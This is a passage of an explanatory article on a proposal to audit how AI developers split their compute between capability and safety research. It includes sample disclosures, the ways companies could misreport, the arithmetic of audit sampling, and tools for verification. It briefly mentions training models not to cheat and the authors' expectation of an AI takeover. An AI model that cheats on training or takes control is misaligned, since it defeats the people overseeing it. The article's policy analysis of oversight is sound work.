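Without the conversion, the interpretability experiment's share of chip-hours would be 11.6 percent instead of 6.8 percent. The conversion ratios are debatable because they compare theoretical speeds. If the developer decided that a GB200 does only twice as much useful work as an H100, the experiment's share would rise to 8.1 percent. Dean and Larsen want companies to publish their ratios so that readers could recalculate the shares using different ones.

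### Classifying the work

Dean and Larsen propose that AI systems and people sort the jobs together. They count work as capability research if it improves capabilities at all, even if it also improves safety. This covers experiments to improve algorithms and data, producing and filtering training data, training more capable models, and any internal use of models for these purposes.

Under this rule, the training run and the training against cheating both count as capability research. Only the interpretability experiment counts as safety research, so the safety share is 6.8 percent. Other ways of counting the third job give very different shares.

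| Treatment of the training against cheating | Safety share of research compute |
|---|---|
| All capability research (Dean and Larsen's rule) | 6.8% |
| 16,000 H100-hours that only measured cheating count as safety | 10% |
| Half counts as safety | 13.4% |
| All safety research | 20% |

In the second row, the same work can be classified differently depending on whether the company logs the measurements and the training as one job or separately. Under the rule, a combined job counts entirely as capability research, but measurements logged separately can count as safety research.

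The interpretability experiment isn't a clear case either. Knowing how a model works inside might help the company build a better one, and if "any" effect is read strictly, the safety share would then be zero. Dean and Larsen leave room for such work by defining the other category as research with minimal effects on capabilities. They concede that a crisp definition is hard to give, but think the exact line doesn't matter much as long as a company can't use work in that category to make large capability gains.

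That is reasonable for a slowdown, because reclassifying the third job as safety research lowers the share of capability research only from 93.2 to 80 percent, a fall of about a seventh. But the same change almost triples the safety share. A definition that is good enough to limit capability research can therefore still be too loose to compare two companies' safety research.

In August, before this proposal appeared, the AI Futures Project had predicted that a regulator would find it very difficult to separate safety work from capability work, because companies know far more about their research than a regulator does and most of it is probably a mixture of the two. The group suggested making companies publish their safety work. It also suggested that auditors could estimate how much a developer would gain by building the results into its own best models, and the regulator would then adjust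 the required amount of safety compute for that gain. The regulator would not have to make a yes-or-no decision on each project, but the auditors' forecast could be just as hard to check.

### The two sample disclosures

Dean and Larsen illustrate the published totals with two hypothetical disclosures, one for a company developing AI at full speed and one for a company that has slowed down.

| Use of compute | Without a slowdown | With a slowdown |
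|---|---|---|
| Capability research | 64% | 19% |
| Customer traffic that the company later trains on | 2% | 1% |
| Other customer traffic | 19% | 51% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle chips | 7% | 7% |

Dean and Larsen add the first two rows together, because customer traffic that a company trains on also improves its models. Capability work therefore takes 66 percent of compute without a slowdown and 20 percent with one. Of the 46 percentage points that the slowdown frees, 32 go to customers, 7 to the classifiers and 7 to other research.

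The example also shows how a slowdown can inflate a safety share. Other research less than triples, from 4 to 11 percent of all compute, but its share of research compute rises from about 6 to 37 percent because capability research shrinks at the same time. Even if other research had stayed at 4 percent of all compute, its share of research compute would have risen to 17 percent.

The totals would come with a description of the method, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve. Dean and Larsen suggest that companies first include the disclosure in the safety framework that California already requires them to publish, then move it somewhere with stronger penalties for misreporting.

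### How a company could misreport

Dean and Larsen list seven ways to defeat their basic method. Their diagram places five of these at the logging stage, before the jobs reach the database. They worry most that a company will do the work on compute outside the company or misclassify capability research as something else.

A company's own log doesn't record work done elsewhere. For example, the AI Futures Project says a developer could have another firm generate training data and send back the best of it. Lifland adds that a developer could use a competitor's models for its own research. Companies can also misclassify work. If managers reward teams for keeping the capability share low, people may describe borderline projects as safety work. Both outsourcing and misclassification can happen without any intent to deceive, so Dean and Larsen would make companies state explicitly that they are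 doing neither. Executives could also lie, or a group of employees could hide work from them.

Dean and Larsen think their basic method couldn't verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies a much stronger reason to cheat. A company that only publishes its figures gains some good publicity by falsifying them. But if every developer had to keep capability research below 15 percent of its compute, a developer that secretly used another 15 percent would have twice as much compute for that research as its competitors.

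### What an error of 6 percent would mean

Dean and Larsen argue that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6 percent, even when companies have strong reasons to cheat. How much this error matters for a safety share depends on what it is a percentage of. If it is 6 percent of the safety compute itself, the true value of a reported 6 percent share would be between about 5.6 and 6.4 percent, which is precise enough.

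Suppose a developer reports 100 units of compute, of which 20 went to capability research and 6 to safety research. Safety research's share of the company's total compute is then 6 percent. How a counting error affects that share depends on which category the error is in.

| What the developer did | True share of capability research | True share of safety research |
|---|---|---|
| Reported correctly | 20% | 6% |
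| Logged 6 units of capability research as customer traffic | 26% | 6% |
| Logged 6 units of capability research as safety research | 26% | 0% |
| Left 6 further units of capability research out of the log | 24.5% | 5.7% |

An audit good enough to enforce a slowdown could still fail to detect that the reported safety share was entirely false. All three errors are tolerable when enforcing a slowdown, since even 26 percent is far below the 66 percent in the first sample disclosure. Hidden chips hardly affect the safety share, but misclassification could mean that the company did no safety research at all.

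An auditor who cared mainly about the safety share could concentrate on the jobs the company had labeled as safety research. These would be a small part of the log, so checking them thoroughly would take less effort than searching the rest for hidden capability work.

### Checking the log

The 30 or so projects that each disclosure would describe are a start on this. The auditor would draw them at random from research outside the capability category, with larger projects more likely to come up. If a tenth of the compute in that category were misclassified, the chance of drawing at least one misclassified project would be about 96 percent:

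chance of drawing at least one = 1 − (1 − misclassified part)^30

If only 2 percent were misclassified, the chance of the sample including a misclassified project would be 45 percent. The sample is better for catching a problem than for measuring it. If 3 of the 30 projects turned out to be capability research, the misclassified share could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 27 percent. The calculation also assumes that the auditor recognizes a misclassified project, which would be difficult from a short description written by the company. The auditor would need to see the code and talk to the people who ran it.

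Lifland describes a second task, which is to make sure the auditors can see all of the compute. They can do part of this with arithmetic. A developer with 100,000 chips has 33.6 million chip-hours in two weeks, so the logged jobs and the idle time must add up to that number. The auditors would need to count the chips from a source other than the log, such as leases and cloud bills.

The idle category would need its own check, because a company could report chips as idle while they were running experiments. Chips draw more power when they work, so electrical measurements could help. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) tests a way to check declared work by comparing measurements of the current that chips draw with a reference, including cases in which the reference is incomplete or corrupt.

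The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) calls computing power one of the most promising things to verify about frontier developers, either by controlling where AI chips go or by changing their design. These approaches could make it harder to hide chips or lie about what the chips are calculating. They would be much less useful for classifying research as safety or capability work, because an interpretability experiment and a capability experiment can involve very similar calculations.

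### Company figures, audited figures and outside estimates

Dean and Larsen's method would produce a figure somewhere between what companies publish now and what outsiders can estimate.

| | Anthropic's 6 percent figure | Audited disclosure | Epoch AI's estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Internal records | Internal records and an auditor's checks | Mainly power capacity, spending and chip sales |
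| Period | One week | Perhaps every two weeks | Mainly the end of each year |
| Who classifies research | Anthropic | The company, with an auditor checking | Nobody |
| Main weakness | Anthropic checked its own work | Hidden or misclassified compute | No figure for safety research |

Anthropic already has the records and has classified a week of them, so an audit would mostly add a second opinion on the classification. Changing the rule for what counts as safety research might matter more, since Anthropic's safety share would probably be lower under Dean and Larsen's stricter rule.

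Epoch AI's range for OpenAI's total computing power at the end of 2025 extends about a quarter above and below its central estimate. Part of the uncertainty is whether the power capacity OpenAI disclosed covers only its computing equipment or whole data centers, which an auditor inside OpenAI could find out by asking. If it covers whole data centers, the estimate falls from 1.74 million H100 equivalents to just over 1 million.

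Outside estimates would still provide a rough check on an audit. If OpenAI had reported a total of 700,000 H100 equivalents for that date, readers would have had good reason to ask why the total was so far below the outside estimate. But an estimate with a 25 percent margin of error can't show whether a company has hidden 6 percent of its chips.

### Criticism of the proposal

Dean and Larsen published quickly because they considered the situation urgent, and they say they are not very confident in any given detail. They roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap on capability compute from January 2027 would add about a year before AI systems start to improve themselves very rapidly. They expect this to be too little to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the year to prepare stronger measures.

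By the start of December, two weeks after the proposal, no outsider appears to have published a detailed critique of their accounting method. The closest criticism concerns limits on compute in general, and some of it comes from their own colleagues. The AI Futures Project wrote in August that most of the extra time from a fixed percentage comes while models are still relatively weak, when the time is worth less. A fixed percentage also gives companies no reward for choosing a safer but more expensive way to build a model. But a government could not easily use it to punish a company it disliked, because the same limit would apply to every developer.

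Another concern is the effect on competition with China. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* concludes that if compute or other inputs were restricted, the United States would lose part of its lead, but probably not all of it. It estimates that Chinese developers are about six or seven months behind and would be about twice as far behind if they couldn't build on American work. Its argument is about restrictions, and a company could publish an audited figure for safety's share of its compute without accepting any.

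The method can miss a real shift toward safety research, a drawback that matters less when the goal is a slowdown. If a developer moved a tenth of its compute from pure capability research to training models not to cheat, its published figures would not change, because the method counts both as capability research.

### Who could audit, and with what access

Dean and Larsen want an independent auditor, and Lifland would ideally like the auditor to have government support. The AI Futures Project would accept either private or government auditors, and wants them to have the same access as a privileged employee, including full records of the safety jobs. It thinks employee interviews and whistleblower protections might be sufficient if the penalties for lying were harsh enough. Interviews could also reveal things that logs don't show, such as that a team whose work is counted as safety research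 is known within the company to be working on the next product.

METR's review of Anthropic, published on November 5, is the nearest precedent for an audit of safety compute. Anthropic provided internal data over about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, and let METR interview employees, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. The review did not check how the company divided its compute, but an audit that did would need similar access.

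METR takes no payment for such work and is funded by donations. But developers give it free use of their models, which it needs for its research, so it isn't wholly independent of them. An accounting firm would have more experience matching records to leases and bills, but would probably need help deciding whether an experiment was safety research. The two tasks could go to different auditors.

Financial audits also offer a model for reporting difficult judgments. US auditors must describe the hardest judgments in a company's accounts, known as critical audit matters. *What Makes a Critical Audit Matter Useful to Investors?* (Usvyatsky, 2026) praises the accounting firm EY's description of how Meta accounted for a data center venture. EY had reviewed agreements that investors couldn't see, but it left out details of the venture's structure, so investors still didn't know how Meta and its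 partners divided decision-making. A compute auditor could similarly describe the largest dual-purpose project and explain its classification without revealing the project's methods.

### Protecting trade secrets

METR's review also shows what can go wrong when a company decides what to remove. The Anthropic cofounder Sam McCandlish wrote that the company had "redacted a lot" from the report, in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster, but accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. The redactions also limited how precisely METR could report its estimates.

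A compute audit could avoid much of this problem because its main result is a short list of percentages. If the company and the auditor agreed which percentages to report before the audit began, the company couldn't later remove a number it disliked. The auditor could read code and project plans on the company's premises and take away only the agreed figures. The descriptions of individual projects would be harder to agree on.

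*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* extends the same principle to cases where the two sides don't trust each other. Devices attached to the network would record what the developer's servers send and receive. A secure computing environment would analyze the records and release only a disclosure in a format agreed beforehand. To guard against tampering, the system would repeat calculations, cross-check the results and physically monitor the equipment.

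*Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), an overview whose author claims no expertise, says the technical tools for verifying AI workloads aren't ready to deploy. These tools matter most for treaties between rival countries, which may not allow each other's inspectors to read their code. A developer willing to admit an auditor can start without these tools, by signing confidentiality agreements and letting the auditor read its compute log on site.
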